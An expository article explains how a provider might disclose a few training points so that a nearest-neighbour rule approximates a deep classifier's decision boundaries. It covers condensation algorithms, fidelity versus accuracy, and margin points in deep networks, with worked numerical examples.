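# Approximating a deep network's decision boundaries with a small disclosed set of training points

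## What is approximated, with what, and for whom

A deep neural network that classifies inputs divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and at the border between two regions, a tiny change to an input can change the network's answer. People who use such a network often want to know where those borders are. The company that trained it could help by publishing its training data, but often it cannot or will not. It may still be able to publish a few training examples, chosen so that a simple rule over them (usually "take the label of the nearest one") gives nearly the same answers as the network. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Shared Deep Learning Models via Explicable Boundary Trees*, reported agreement above 99.5% using fewer than 0.3% of the training points, arranged in a tree. They also used the network itself to measure the distances between points, so the figure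 does not show how much of the agreement comes from the disclosed points and how much from the network.

### Regions and boundaries

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, takes a greyscale image and returns one of the ten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a 784-dimensional space. The space of raw inputs is called the input space.

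A neural network computes its label in stages called layers. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) writes the input as h₀(x) = x and the output of each later layer as hₗ(x) = φₗ(hₗ₋₁(x)), where φₗ turns the previous list of numbers into a new one. The lists a layer produces are also points, and the space they lie in is called a representation space. Two images that differ in most of their pixels can lie close together in a late representation space if the network has learned to treat them alike.

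The last layer produces one raw score for each class. Most classifiers then use the softmax function to turn these scores, z₁, …, zₖ, into a vector called the softmax output. Entry i of this vector is exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)), the usual formula, given in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The entries are always positive and sum to one, and the label is the class with the largest entry.

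A decision region is the set of inputs to which a classifier gives the same label, and a decision boundary is the set of inputs where two decision regions meet. In Lee and colleagues' formal definition, an input x lies on the boundary between classes i and j if, within every distance ε > 0 of x, there is another input x′ such that one of the two gets label i and the other gets label j. The boundary of the whole classifier is the union of these sets over all pairs of classes. A network's scores normally vary continuously with the input, so the two highest softmax entries are equal on the boundary, for example 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

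For an MNIST classifier, the decision boundary is a surface in 784 dimensions. Nobody can draw it, and the network does not store a list of the points on it. Running the network on an input shows which side of the boundary the input is on.

### The nearest-neighbour rule and its cells

The nearest-neighbour rule needs no training. It stores some labelled examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. Its boundary, unlike a network's, follows directly from the positions of the stored examples.

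Suppose the plane contains two examples, one labelled A at (0, 0) and one labelled B at (4, 0). A point (x, y) is equally far from both when x² + y² = (x − 4)² + y², which simplifies to x = 2. The boundary is this vertical line, the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining the two examples. Points to its left get label A, and points to its right get label B.

With more examples, each one has its own cell, the set of points closer to it than to any other example. Together, the cells form a Voronoi diagram. Eppstein (2021), in *Finding Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification*, describes each cell as an intersection of half-spaces, each bounded by the flat surface halfway between the cell's example and one of the others. The surface between two cells belongs to the decision boundary only if their examples have different labels.

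Four examples are enough to give the boundary two bends. Suppose two examples labelled A are at (0, 0) and (0, 4), and two labelled B are at (2, 0) and (4, 4). Along the lower part of the boundary, the nearest A is (0, 0) and the nearest B is (2, 0), so the boundary runs straight up the line x = 1. At height 2, the nearest A becomes (0, 4) while the nearest B is still (2, 0), so the boundary slants to the right, from (1, 2) to (2, 2.5). From there on, the nearest B is (4, 4), and the boundary runs straight up x = 2. The line separating the two As, along y = 2, is not part of the boundary because crossing it doesn't change the label.

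Adding a fifth example, labelled A, at (−6, 0) changes no point's label, because the new cell lies wholly inside the region that the other two As already held. The boundary depends on the examples whose cells touch it, so a small disclosed set might be able to stand in for a large one. The set can be smaller when the boundary is nearly straight, because every wall is flat and a strongly curved boundary needs many short walls.

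The shape of the walls also depends on the space where one measures distances, because the walls are flat only in that space. If the distances are between softmax outputs, the walls are flat in the space of softmax outputs, but the set of images that the network maps to a wall can be as crooked as the network's own boundary. A few disclosed points can then reproduce a very intricate division of the images, because the network's mapping from images to outputs is intricate.

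### What the provider keeps and what the user gets

Wu and colleagues had in mind companies that offer trained networks in the cloud and charge by use. They presented a version of the work at the World Wide Web Conference in Lyon under the title *Sharing Deep Neural Network Models with Interpretation* (2018). A buyer sees an accuracy figure and a confidence value for each answer, but these may be of little use on unfamiliar data. In an example from the 2017 paper, a network trained only on the digits 0 to 8 labelled an image of a 9 as a 4 with high confidence. Access to the training data would show the buyer that it contained no 9s. But releasing all the data would raise privacy concerns and could help competitors, since the data may be much of what the company has to sell. If the provider also withholds the network's structure, the buyer cannot use methods that inspect its internal units.

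Such secrecy is common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies that build large general-purpose models each year, found that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. Medical software is closer to the case of a bought classifier. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* studied devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration and found that 95.5% came without a report of the demographics of the patients they were tested on. A hospital using such a device lacks even a summary of who those patients were, let alone their records.

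The provider has the network's weights (the numbers set by training) and all of the training data. It can compute the output of any layer for any input and search the training data for suitable points to disclose. The user has the disclosed set and some inputs of their own. The user may also be able to query the network, which means sending it an input and receiving either only a label or the full softmax output.

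These differences in access determine what a user can do with the disclosed points. Without queries, or with queries that return only labels, the user has to compare inputs in the input space, by computing pixel distances or by looking. If queries return softmax outputs, the user can also measure distances between those. Wu and colleagues do this by passing a new image through the network and then searching for the stored example nearest to the resulting vector. But a user who has an image's softmax output already has the network's label for it, which is the class with the largest entry. The disclosed points are therefore useful to such a user only if they add something to the label, for instance by showing similar images that the network classified differently.

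### Fidelity and accuracy

A nearest-neighbour rule over disclosed points is one kind of surrogate, a simpler model built to reproduce the original's predictions. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe the general method in *Understanding surrogate explanations*. One takes a trained model f, picks some inputs, records f's predictions on them, and fits a simple model to these pairs, without using the true labels. A training image's label in the training data can differ from the one the network gives it, so each disclosed point needs the network's label. The tree-building algorithm of Wu and colleagues accordingly takes the network's predictions as its input.

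Poyiadzi and colleagues also point out that a surrogate is easier to keep simple if it has to match the original only in a small part of the input space. A disclosed set that a provider issues once, for all users and all inputs, must match the network everywhere, so it needs more points.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same label, and accuracy is the share on which a model gives the true label. Suppose a network labels ten images of 2s and 7s correctly except for one 7 with a long bottom stroke, which it calls a 2. A surrogate that repeats all ten answers, including the mistake, has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. Another surrogate that labels that 7 correctly and otherwise agrees with the network has 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy. The second surrogate would be better at reading digits, but it would mislead a user who wants to know how the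 network treats 7s with long bottom strokes.

Accuracy and fidelity constrain each other, because two models that are nearly always right must nearly always agree, however they work inside. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two independently trained models, one with 75% accuracy and one with 95%, which must agree on at least 70% of inputs though neither is a copy of the other. On MNIST, the network studied by Wu and colleagues erred on 0.56% of test images and their tree on 0.59%, so the two had to agree on at least 98.85%. The reported fidelity of 99.72% is less than one percentage point above that minimum. The result on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is more informative. The error rates of 7.10% and 7.23% guarantee only 85.67% agreement, and the reported fidelity was 99.56%. That figure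 is an F-measure, but if one reads it as the share of matching labels, the tree repeated at least about 94 in every 100 of the network's mistakes, which shows that it copied the network and was not merely another good classifier. It is less clear whether the 119 disclosed photographs account for this match, because the distances came from the network's own softmax outputs.

A closer copy need not be a better classifier, either. Stanton and colleagues studied knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). When both networks had the same design and sorted photographs into a hundred classes, training the student on more images raised its fidelity to the teacher but lowered its accuracy. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its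 teacher and its performance on reasoning tasks.

### Three aims, three tests

A provider might disclose training points to reproduce the network's answers, to show where its decision boundaries are, or to let a person predict what it will do. Success at one of these aims does not imply success at the others. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that an evaluation should match the claimed contribution.

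Reproduction is the easiest to test. One runs the surrogate and the network on inputs not used to build the surrogate and counts how often their outputs match.

An approximation can have a high fidelity count and still get the boundary badly wrong. If the four examples in the plane, whose boundary has two bends, are replaced with just two, an A at (0, 2) and a B at (3, 2), the new boundary is the straight line x = 1.5. Both boundaries lie between x = 1 and x = 2, so if no test input falls in that strip, fidelity is 100% even though both bends are gone. Real test images also tend to be clear cases that lie away from the boundary. Lee and colleagues object to judging a modified network by its test accuracy for the same reason, and they count disagreements only among inputs within a set distance of the original network's boundary. A provider who claims to show users the boundary needs a test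 of that kind.

A surrogate can reproduce a network's answers perfectly without helping a person predict them. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the extreme example of a model's full weight matrix, which reproduces every answer by definition but which hardly anyone could use to predict one. A network's simulatability is how well a person can predict its answers on new inputs. The direct test is what Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, in which a person sees the explanation and an input and has to state the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

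Asking people whether an explanation helped is easier than testing whether they can predict the model, but it measures something different. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five explanation methods and found that users' ratings of an explanation did not predict how well it helped them anticipate the model. A trial showing that a method helps in one use also does not show that it will help in others. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 1,150 participants on methods that mark the important parts of an input, and found that the benefit varied widely across three realistic scenarios. Some researchers have replaced the human participants with language models. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), a language model's predictions in this role can stay the same whether or not it receives the explanation,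 because it relies on prior knowledge of the task.

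## Choosing points by where they lie

A nearest-neighbour classifier has to store its training data and search through it for every new input, so researchers in the 1960s began looking for points they could delete without changing the classifier's answers much. The resulting methods need only a label for each point and a way to measure distance. A provider can use them to imitate a network by replacing each training point's original label with the one the network assigns.

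### Labels from the network

Suppose a network takes a single number as input and returns A below 4.6 and B above it. Its training points lie at 0, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, so it labels the first three A and the last three B. Suppose also that somebody mislabelled the point at 2 as B in the training data, and that the network did not learn the mistake. With the training labels, the nearest-neighbour rule over all six points changes its answer at 1, 3 and 4.5. A consistent subset is a subset of the training points whose nearest-neighbour rule reproduces the label of every training point, and here any such subset must contain 0, 2, 4 and 5. Those four points create a region of Bs around 2 that the network does not have. With the network's labels, that region disappears and two points are enough for a consistent subset.

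Labeling the disclosed points with the network's predictions also makes the surrogate repeat the network's mistakes, as high fidelity requires. In *Alike Parts*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) also attach the model's prediction to each example they disclose.

Older methods dealt with stray labels by deleting points. Wilson's editing, which Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and Toussaint describe, removes every point whose label differs from the majority among its k nearest neighbours, then applies the nearest-neighbour rule to the rest. Its error rate approaches the lowest that any classifier can reach as the data grows without limit. This is a reason to use it for accuracy, but it can make the approximation less faithful to the network, because a point that the network labels differently from its surroundings may mark a real bend in the boundary.

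### Hart's condensed nearest neighbour rule

Peter Hart introduced the consistent subset in 1968, along with an algorithm for finding one, the condensed nearest neighbour rule. Angiulli's *Fast Nearest Neighbor Condensation for Large Data Sets Classification* (2007) presents a faster version. Hart's rule starts with one point in a store and goes through the others in turn, adding each point whose label differs from that of its nearest stored point. It then goes through the remaining points again, and repeats this until a complete pass adds nothing. It must stop because every earlier pass adds at least one point. The final store is consistent because the last pass has confirmed that every point outside it has the same label as its nearest stored point.

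The rule processes the six points in ascending order, using the network's labels, and the store starts with the point at 0, an A. The points at 2 and 4 are also As, matching their nearest stored point, so the rule skips them. The point at 5 is a B, but its nearest stored point is an A, so the rule adds it. The points at 7 and 9 are Bs and are closest to 5, so the rule skips them too. After one pass the store is {0, 5}, which puts the boundary at 2.5.

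This boundary is badly wrong and mislabels the training point at 4, which is four units from the stored A and one unit from the stored B. The rule skipped this point earlier, when the store held no Bs. A second pass adds it, which moves the boundary to 4.5, and a third pass adds nothing. The final store is {0, 4, 5}. The point at 0 no longer affects the boundary, but the rule never removes a stored point.

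The boundary at 4.5 still differs from the network's boundary at 4.6, so the network labels every input between them A and the stored points label it B. Choosing different points can't fix this, because the rule's boundary always lies halfway between an A and a B, and the nine possible pairs have midpoints at 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 or 6.5. The data has no points between 4 and 5, and the network's boundary could be anywhere in that gap without changing the label of any training point.

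### The effect of processing order

Hart's rule gives different results depending on the order in which it processes the points. If it starts with those nearest the network's boundary, the point at 5 comes first, at a distance of 0.4, and the point at 4 comes second, at 0.6. The rule stores 5, then stores 4 as well because 5 alone would give it the wrong label. Every other point is then closest to a stored point with the right label, so the result after a single pass is {5, 4}, with a boundary at 4.5. The ascending order needed three points and an extra pass to reach the same boundary.

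Other orders can also lead to two points. An order that begins with 2 and 7 keeps only those, and their midpoint is also 4.5, as is the midpoint of 0 and 9. But these wider pairs work only because their points happen to lie at nearly equal distances from the network's boundary. If the network changes its answer somewhere between a kept A and a kept B, their midpoint can be wrong by at most half the distance between them. That limit is 0.5 for 4 and 5 but 4.5 for 0 and 9, so a provider should choose close pairs rather than depend on luck.

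To put the points in this order, the provider must know how far each is from the boundary. The two largest entries of a softmax output are equal on the boundary, so an output whose two largest entries are p and q lies (p − q)/√2 away from it. For example, the output (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) is about 0.30 from the boundary. Wu and colleagues instead estimate the distance by fitting a flat surface for each class that separates it from all the others with the widest possible margin, as a support vector machine does. They then sort the training points by their distance from the surface for their own class. The fitted surface may not coincide with the network's boundary, so the two methods can produce different orders.

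*The Boundary Forest Algorithm for Online Supervised and Unsupervised Learning* (Mathy, Derbinsky and colleagues, 2015) describes the boundary tree, which also adds a point only when the existing ones mislabel it and is designed for data that arrives one example at a time. Wu and colleagues found that adding points in random order tended to put too many in the tree. Their ordinary boundary trees held an average of 263 points for MNIST, with a standard deviation of 39, and 392 for CIFAR-10, while their EB-trees held 102 for MNIST and 119 for CIFAR-10. Besides sorting the points, EB-trees use boundary stitching, which picks a next point that is close to the last one but across a boundary, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sorting.

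The training points alone can also determine a fixed order. Flores-Velazco and Mount (2019), in *Guarantees on Nearest-Neighbor Condensation heuristics*, sort the points by distance to their nearest enemy, the closest point with a different label. They then keep a point only if no point already kept is closer to it than its nearest enemy. On the line, 4 and 5 come first, with their enemies one unit away, and the method keeps both. The point at 2 has its nearest enemy three units away and a kept point two units away, so the method drops it. It drops the other three for the same reason, which leaves {4, 5} again. The method doesn't query the network about inputs between the training points, so it would choose the same pair whether the network's boundary were at 4.1 or 4.9.

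Angiulli's version of Hart's rule doesn't depend on the order of the points because it starts from the centre of each class. In each round, for each stored example that mislabels any points, it adds one of those points, usually the one closest to that example. On the line, it starts with 2 and 7, finds no errors and stops.

### Keeping the whole boundary

A consistent subset can move the boundary as long as no training point changes sides. A stricter aim is to keep the full training set's boundary exactly where it is, which requires keeping the relevant points, also called border points. A point is relevant if deleting it would change the label of some input, whether or not that input is in the training data. On the line, the relevant points are 4 and 5. Deleting 4 would move the boundary to 3.5, but deleting 0 would not move it.

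Bremner and colleagues showed in 2005 how to find the relevant points in the plane in time proportional to n log k, where n is the number of training points and k the number of relevant ones. Eppstein later gave a simple algorithm for any dimension. It first builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the training points. If a link joins two points with different labels, both are relevant. No other training point is as close to the link's midpoint as these two are, so their cells share a wall there. This step finds at least one wall on every separate piece of the boundary.

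The algorithm then follows each piece from wall to wall. For each relevant point r, it moves every point with a different label from distance s to distance 1/s in the same direction, so points close to r end up far away. It then draws the smallest convex shape that contains r and the moved points. Every point at a corner of this shape is relevant. The algorithm repeats this step for each newly found point until no more appear. On the line, the only link between different labels joins 4 and 5. Around 4, the Bs at distances 1, 3 and 5 move to distances 1, 1/3 and 1/5. The point at 5 is now the farthest out and is already on the list, so the search ends. *Improved Search of Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification* (2022) speeds up this procedure.

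Eppstein proves that deleting all the irrelevant points at once does not change any input's label. He leaves open whether a smaller subset could have the same boundary. Rohrer and Weber (2023), in *Reducing Nearest Neighbor Training Sets Optimally and Exactly*, show that no smaller subset does if no three points lie on a line and no four on a circle. Each wall of the boundary lies halfway between two points, and in such an arrangement no other pair has the same halfway surface, so both points have to stay. The six points on the line are an exception because three pairs share the midpoint 4.5. Data with continuous random noise almost never contains such coincidences.

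Keeping the exact boundary can require many points, however. Eppstein gives a rough, admittedly non-rigorous estimate that n training points in d dimensions with a smooth boundary might leave about n^((d − 1)/d) relevant ones. For 60,000 points, that is about 245 in the plane but about 59,000 in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. Real images do not spread evenly over all 784 dimensions, so the true number may be lower, but an exact reduction in pixel space is unlikely to come close to 102 points. To disclose so few, a provider has to let the boundary move or measure distances in a space where the classes are easier to separate. The EB-tree does both. An exact reduction would also be of limited value here, because it would preserve the boundary of the full nearest-neighbour rule, at 4.5 in the example, rather than the network's boundary at 4.6.

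A simpler test uses the Gabriel graph. Two training points p and q are neighbours in this graph if the ball whose diameter is the segment between them contains no other training point, which means that no third point r satisfies |p − r|² + |q − r|² < |p − q|². As Aupetit (2003) explains, the Gabriel graph is part of the Delaunay graph, which joins points whose cells share a wall. To condense the training set, one keeps only the points that have a Gabriel neighbour with a different label.

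This test can miss a relevant point. Suppose a B lies at (0, 0) and two As lie at (2, 1) and (4, 0). The ball whose diameter joins the B to the A at (4, 0) contains the A at (2, 1), so (4, 0) has no Gabriel neighbour in class B and the method drops it. But the cell of (4, 0) shares a wall with the B's cell, along the line x = 2 below y = −1.5, so dropping the point changes the label of an input at (2.5, −3.5) from A to B. The change affects only inputs well below all three training points, and the stretch of boundary between the B and the A at (2, 1) stays where it was.

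Researchers have also used the graph for editing in Wilson's sense, by deleting points whose labels differ from those of most of their Gabriel neighbours. Sanchez, Pla and Ferri combined this with condensing in *Using Geometric Information in Prototype Selection for the Nearest Neighbour Rule*. On artificial and real data, their schemes classified more accurately than the classical editing methods and about as accurately as Hart's rule. Only the condensing step is appropriate for a provider using the network's labels.

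### How small a consistent subset can be

None of these methods guarantees the smallest consistent subset. Finding it is NP-hard, even with only two labels, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Nisnevitch (2014), in *Near-optimal sample compression for nearest neighbors*, proved an upper limit on the size of a consistent subset that one can find quickly. The limit depends on the scaled margin γ, the smallest distance between two points with different labels when distances are scaled so that the largest between any two points is 1. Their method goes through the points and keeps each one that is at least γ away from all those already kept. Every deleted point is then closer than γ to some kept point, and points that close must have the same label, so the kept set is consistent.

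It keeps at most ⌈1/γ⌉^(D + 1) points, where D is the doubling dimension of the data. D is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of half-radius balls that is enough to cover any ball. On a line, two half-length intervals cover any interval, so D is 1.

In the example, the closest A and B are 1 apart and the most distant points are 9 apart, so γ is 1/9 and the limit is 9², or 81 points. This limit is not useful because the training set has only six points. The method keeps all six because no two are less than one unit apart, even though two points would be enough. A single close pair with different labels makes the method keep closely spaced points everywhere, including deep inside each class.

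Gottlieb and colleagues also proved that it is NP-hard to come within a factor of 2^((D log(1/γ))^(1 − o(1))) of the smallest size, where o(1) shrinks towards zero. Their upper bound is roughly 2^(D log(1/γ)), so the two bounds nearly match. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and ordinary data can be much easier. For consistent subsets of graphs, *Improved Learning with Structure* (2026) still lists approximation algorithms as future work.

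Hart's rule has no size guarantee, but in practice it often keeps far fewer points. Gottlieb and colleagues compared it with their own method on forest-cover data, using samples of 2,000 points, half from one type of cover and half from the rest. For one type, with Euclidean distance, their method kept 1,983 points on average and Hart's rule kept 855. Hart's subset was less accurate on new data, at 73.8% against 76.2% for the full sample. For another type, Hart's rule kept only 31 points and their method kept 1,585, which an added pruning step reduced to about 176. The number of points a provider must disclose therefore depends heavily on the classification task, and a subset that classifies every training point correctly can still be less accurate than the full sample on new inputs.

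A theorem from earlier work on sample compression limits that loss. Suppose a subset of d points labels all n examples in a random sample correctly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new inputs from the same source is at most ((d + 1) ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − d). If the labels come from the network, this formula limits how often the subset disagrees with the network. For a two-class network, 60,000 examples and 102 kept points, disagreement is at most 1.9% with 95% confidence. With 1,000 kept points, the limit rises to 18.7%. A small disclosed set that reproduces all the labels is therefore evidence of high fidelity in itself.

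However, the theorem assumes that each example's label does not depend on which other examples are in the sample. A network's labels for its own training data break this assumption, because those examples determined the network's weights. The guarantee would hold if the provider chose the points from data it had kept out of training.

The formula also covers only the average over many inputs. *Coresets for the Nearest-Neighbor Rule* (2020) defines a type of subset with a guarantee for every input. The nearest point in the subset must have the same label as some training point that is almost as close to the input as the nearest training point. Finding the smallest such subset is again NP-hard. An input near the boundary has training points with both labels at almost the same distance, so either label can satisfy the guarantee there.

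### Boundary points and typical points

The points closest to a boundary tend to be odd members of their classes, such as a handwritten 7 that looks like a 2. Other selection methods look for typical members. Bien and Tibshirani (2011) draw a ball of the same radius around every training point and choose prototypes whose balls cover their own class and avoid the others. They minimise the number of points that no prototype of their own class covers, plus the number of times a prototype covers a point from another class, plus a penalty for each prototype. In the example, with a radius of 2.5, the ball around point 2 covers all the As and no Bs, and the ball around point 7 covers all the Bs and no As, so the method chooses these two points.

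This objective is related to Hart's. If a prototype of the right class covers a point and no other class's prototype does, the point's nearest prototype has the right label. A set of prototypes is therefore a consistent subset if it leaves no point uncovered and has no prototype covering a point of another class. Otherwise, the prototypes mislabel at most as many training points as there are such faults.

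MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo introduced in 2016, chooses prototypes whose distribution resembles that of the full dataset. It then adds "criticisms", which are examples from parts of the data that the prototypes represent poorly. A criticism may lie near a boundary, but it may also be an unusual example deep inside a class.

Typical points can put the boundary in the wrong place when one class is more spread out than the other. Suppose the Bs are instead at 5, 9 and 13, while the As and the network's boundary stay where they were. The most central A is then 2 and the most central B is 9, so the boundary between them falls at 5.5 and the training point at 5 is mislabeled. Angiulli's algorithm starts from these two points and has to add 5 and then 4, ending with four points. Taking the points nearest the network's boundary first still gives {5, 4}.

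Karolczak and Stefanowski tested how well typical training points, or prototypes, can approximate random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. Using six sets of tabular data, they first chose prototypes to minimise the total distance from each training point to its nearest prototype. They then applied the nearest-neighbour rule to the prototypes and measured fidelity, which is how often the rule matched the forest on separate test data. With an equal number of prototypes for each class, fidelity was 93.2% on data about apple quality and 79.8% on data about wine, compared with 83.3% and 70.5% for a single decision tree trained to imitate the forest. A version of the objective that favours prototypes with different important features raised the best fidelity on the wine data to 86.7%, but the improvement across all the data sets was not statistically significant by the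 usual standard (p ≈ 0.068).

These results show that typical points can approximate a model quite well, but the distances again came from the model. Two inputs counted as close if many of the forest's trees sent them to the same final branch. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Karolczak and Stefanowski picked the settings that gave the highest fidelity on the test data. They suggest using distances in a late layer for neural networks, but they did not test any.

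Whether boundary points or typical points are more useful depends on the inputs and on how precisely the user can measure distance. An input at 4.4, close to the boundary, is 0.4 from the disclosed A and 0.6 from the disclosed B if the provider shows the boundary points 4 and 5, but 2.4 and 2.6 away if it shows the typical points 2 and 7. The boundary points make this comparison easier. For an input at 0, a clear case, the typical points make it easier, because the distances are 2 and 7 rather than 4 and 5. Someone comparing images by eye could easily misjudge which of the two boundary points is closer to that input.

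Wu and colleagues leave out points far from the boundaries, arguing that the network's answers there usually agree with human intuition. In their method the network computes the distances, so the difference between 4 and 5 is large enough to show which point is nearer. A user without softmax outputs would be better off with some typical points as well. On the line, adding 2 and 7 to the boundary pair leaves the boundary at 4.5 and puts the input at 0 two units from the nearest A and five from the nearest B, but it requires disclosing two more training points.

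## Choosing points by their part in training

Condensing methods use only the positions and labels of the training points. A provider also knows how training produced the network's boundary, and could disclose the points that determined the boundary. For support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, those points can be identified exactly.

### Support vectors

A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat surface and leaves the widest possible gap on both sides. Let y be −1 for label A and +1 for label B. The machine computes a score w·x + b for an input x and assigns label B if the score is positive. Training finds the shortest vector w for which every training point satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1. The distance from the surface to the nearest training point, called the margin, is then 1/‖w‖, so the shortest w gives the widest margin.

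The best w is a weighted sum of the training points, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, in which no αᵢ is negative. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for an optimum also require αᵢ(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1) = 0 for every point. If a point lies beyond the margin, yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1 is positive, so its αᵢ must be zero and, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, the point drops out of the sum. The points with positive weights lie exactly on the margin and are called support vectors.

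In the earlier example of six points on a line, the As are at 0, 2 and 4 and the Bs are at 5, 7 and 9. The solution is w = 2 and b = −9, which puts the boundary at 4.5. The points at 4 and 5 have scores of −1 and +1, and each has a weight of 2, which gives w = 2 × 5 − 2 × 4 = 2. The point at 0 has a score of −9, far beyond the required −1, and a weight of zero. A provider could delete every point except those at 4 and 5, train the machine again and get the same boundary.

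In this example, the nearest-neighbour rule over the two support vectors gives the same boundary, but in more dimensions it often does not. Suppose there is an A at (0, 0) and there are Bs at (2, 2) and (2, −2). All three are support vectors, and the machine's boundary is the line x = 1, so it labels the input (1.5, 0) as B. That input is 1.5 units from the A and about 2.1 from each B, so the nearest-neighbour rule labels it as A. The machine's boundary depends on both Bs together, while the nearest-neighbour rule labels each input using only the closest stored point. To reproduce the machine's boundary, a user who receives the support vectors therefore also needs their weights or has to train a machine on them.

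Support vector machines can also have curved boundaries. Replacing the product of two points with a kernel k(x, x′), a function that measures their similarity, changes the score to Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b.

### Margin points in deep networks

Training can push an ordinary deep network towards maximising a margin, even though the network isn't designed to do so. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a result of this kind for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L, and leaves every label unchanged. Many standard networks are homogeneous if one removes their bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, and L is then the number of layers.

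A two-class network that labels every training point correctly still has a loss above zero, because the usual losses shrink roughly like e^(−q) as a point's score q for its own label grows. Training can keep reducing the loss by enlarging the weights. If two points have scores of 10 and 12, the first contributes about 7 times as much to the loss as the second. Once larger weights have raised the scores to 50 and 60, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much. Nearly all further change in the weights then comes from the points with the lowest scores.

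Lyu and Li considered the problem of making the weight vector θ as short as possible while yₙΦ(θ; xₙ) ≥ 1 for every training point, where Φ is the network's output. They proved that if training continues forever, any direction θ keeps returning to satisfies the KKT conditions for this problem. The weights in that direction have the form θ = Σ λₙyₙ∇Φ(θ; xₙ), where ∇Φ lists how fast the output changes with each weight, and λₙ is zero for every point off the margin. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, showed that the direction converges. Their proof assumes two classes, infinitesimally small training steps and a starting loss low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training point correctly. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to mirror flow, a more general training rule,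 where points off the margin again have zero weight in the conditions.

The formula for θ leads to one for the output. In a homogeneous network, the product of θ and ∇Φ(θ; x) equals L times Φ(θ; x). Multiplying both sides of the formula by ∇Φ(θ; x) therefore gives

Φ(θ; x) = (1/L) Σ λₙyₙ ∇Φ(θ; xₙ)·∇Φ(θ; x).

This is the score of a support vector machine with a kernel, and only margin points contribute to it. In the limit, the margin points and their weights therefore reproduce the network exactly. But computing the kernel requires the gradient with respect to every network weight, and a user who can compute that already has the whole network and could run it instead.

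Training of real networks also stops well short of the limit. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 passes through the data at a constant learning rate, and its margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, was still growing slowly. A schedule that took larger steps as the loss fell widened the margin much faster and brought the training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. At any ordinary stopping point, training points off the margin still contribute to the weights.

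Even at the limit, a deep network's margin need not be the widest possible. For a support vector machine, any solution of the KKT conditions is the best one, but a deep network's problem can have many solutions of differing quality. This matters if a user wants to retrain a network from its margin points. *On-the-Fly OVD Adaptation with FLAME* (2025), which adapts object detectors using a few samples, argues that deleting all the other points leaves the limiting classifier unchanged. The original network does still satisfy the conditions after the deletion, but retraining on the smaller set could reach a different solution that mislabels some of the deleted points. The proof does not exclude this, because it assumes that every other solution also meets the constraints that had slack in the original one.

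A margin point also isn't necessarily the training point closest to the boundary in the input space. It has the lowest score for its label, but the score can rise more steeply in some parts of the space than in others. There may be many margin points. *Sample Compression, Support Vectors, and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2018) describes networks trained to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, in which about a tenth of the training points had nonzero weights. A tenth of the MNIST training set is 6,000 images, whereas the EB-tree of Wu and colleagues has 102.

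*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) looks for the same sparsity in language models trained on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and finds that support vectors among the pairs determine the direction of the solution. The result is exact only for a simplified model in which the gradients stay fixed at their starting values.

### Deep support vectors

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Support Vectors*, applied conditions of this kind to standard image classifiers, including a residual network, even though the theory excludes networks with skip connections. They looked for images xᵢ and nonnegative coefficients λᵢ such that −Σ λᵢ∇L(xᵢ), where L is the loss, is close to the trained network's weight vector. The network must also label the images correctly, and the images must look natural.

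They leave out the condition that gives points off the margin zero weight, because imposing it would take too much computation. Instead, they offer indirect evidence that the network's softmax outputs become more evenly spread over the classes as their procedure adjusts the candidate images, which suggests that the images move towards a boundary. They acknowledge that the correspondence with true support vectors is intuitive and not proved.

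The method can rank existing training images by their λᵢ or generate new images. On CIFAR-10, networks retrained on the highest-ranked images were more accurate than those retrained on random ones. With 50 generated images per class, a retrained network reached 53.6% accuracy if the procedure had started from real training images, and 39.4% if it had used none. With ten per class, the accuracies were 37.9% and 30.4%.

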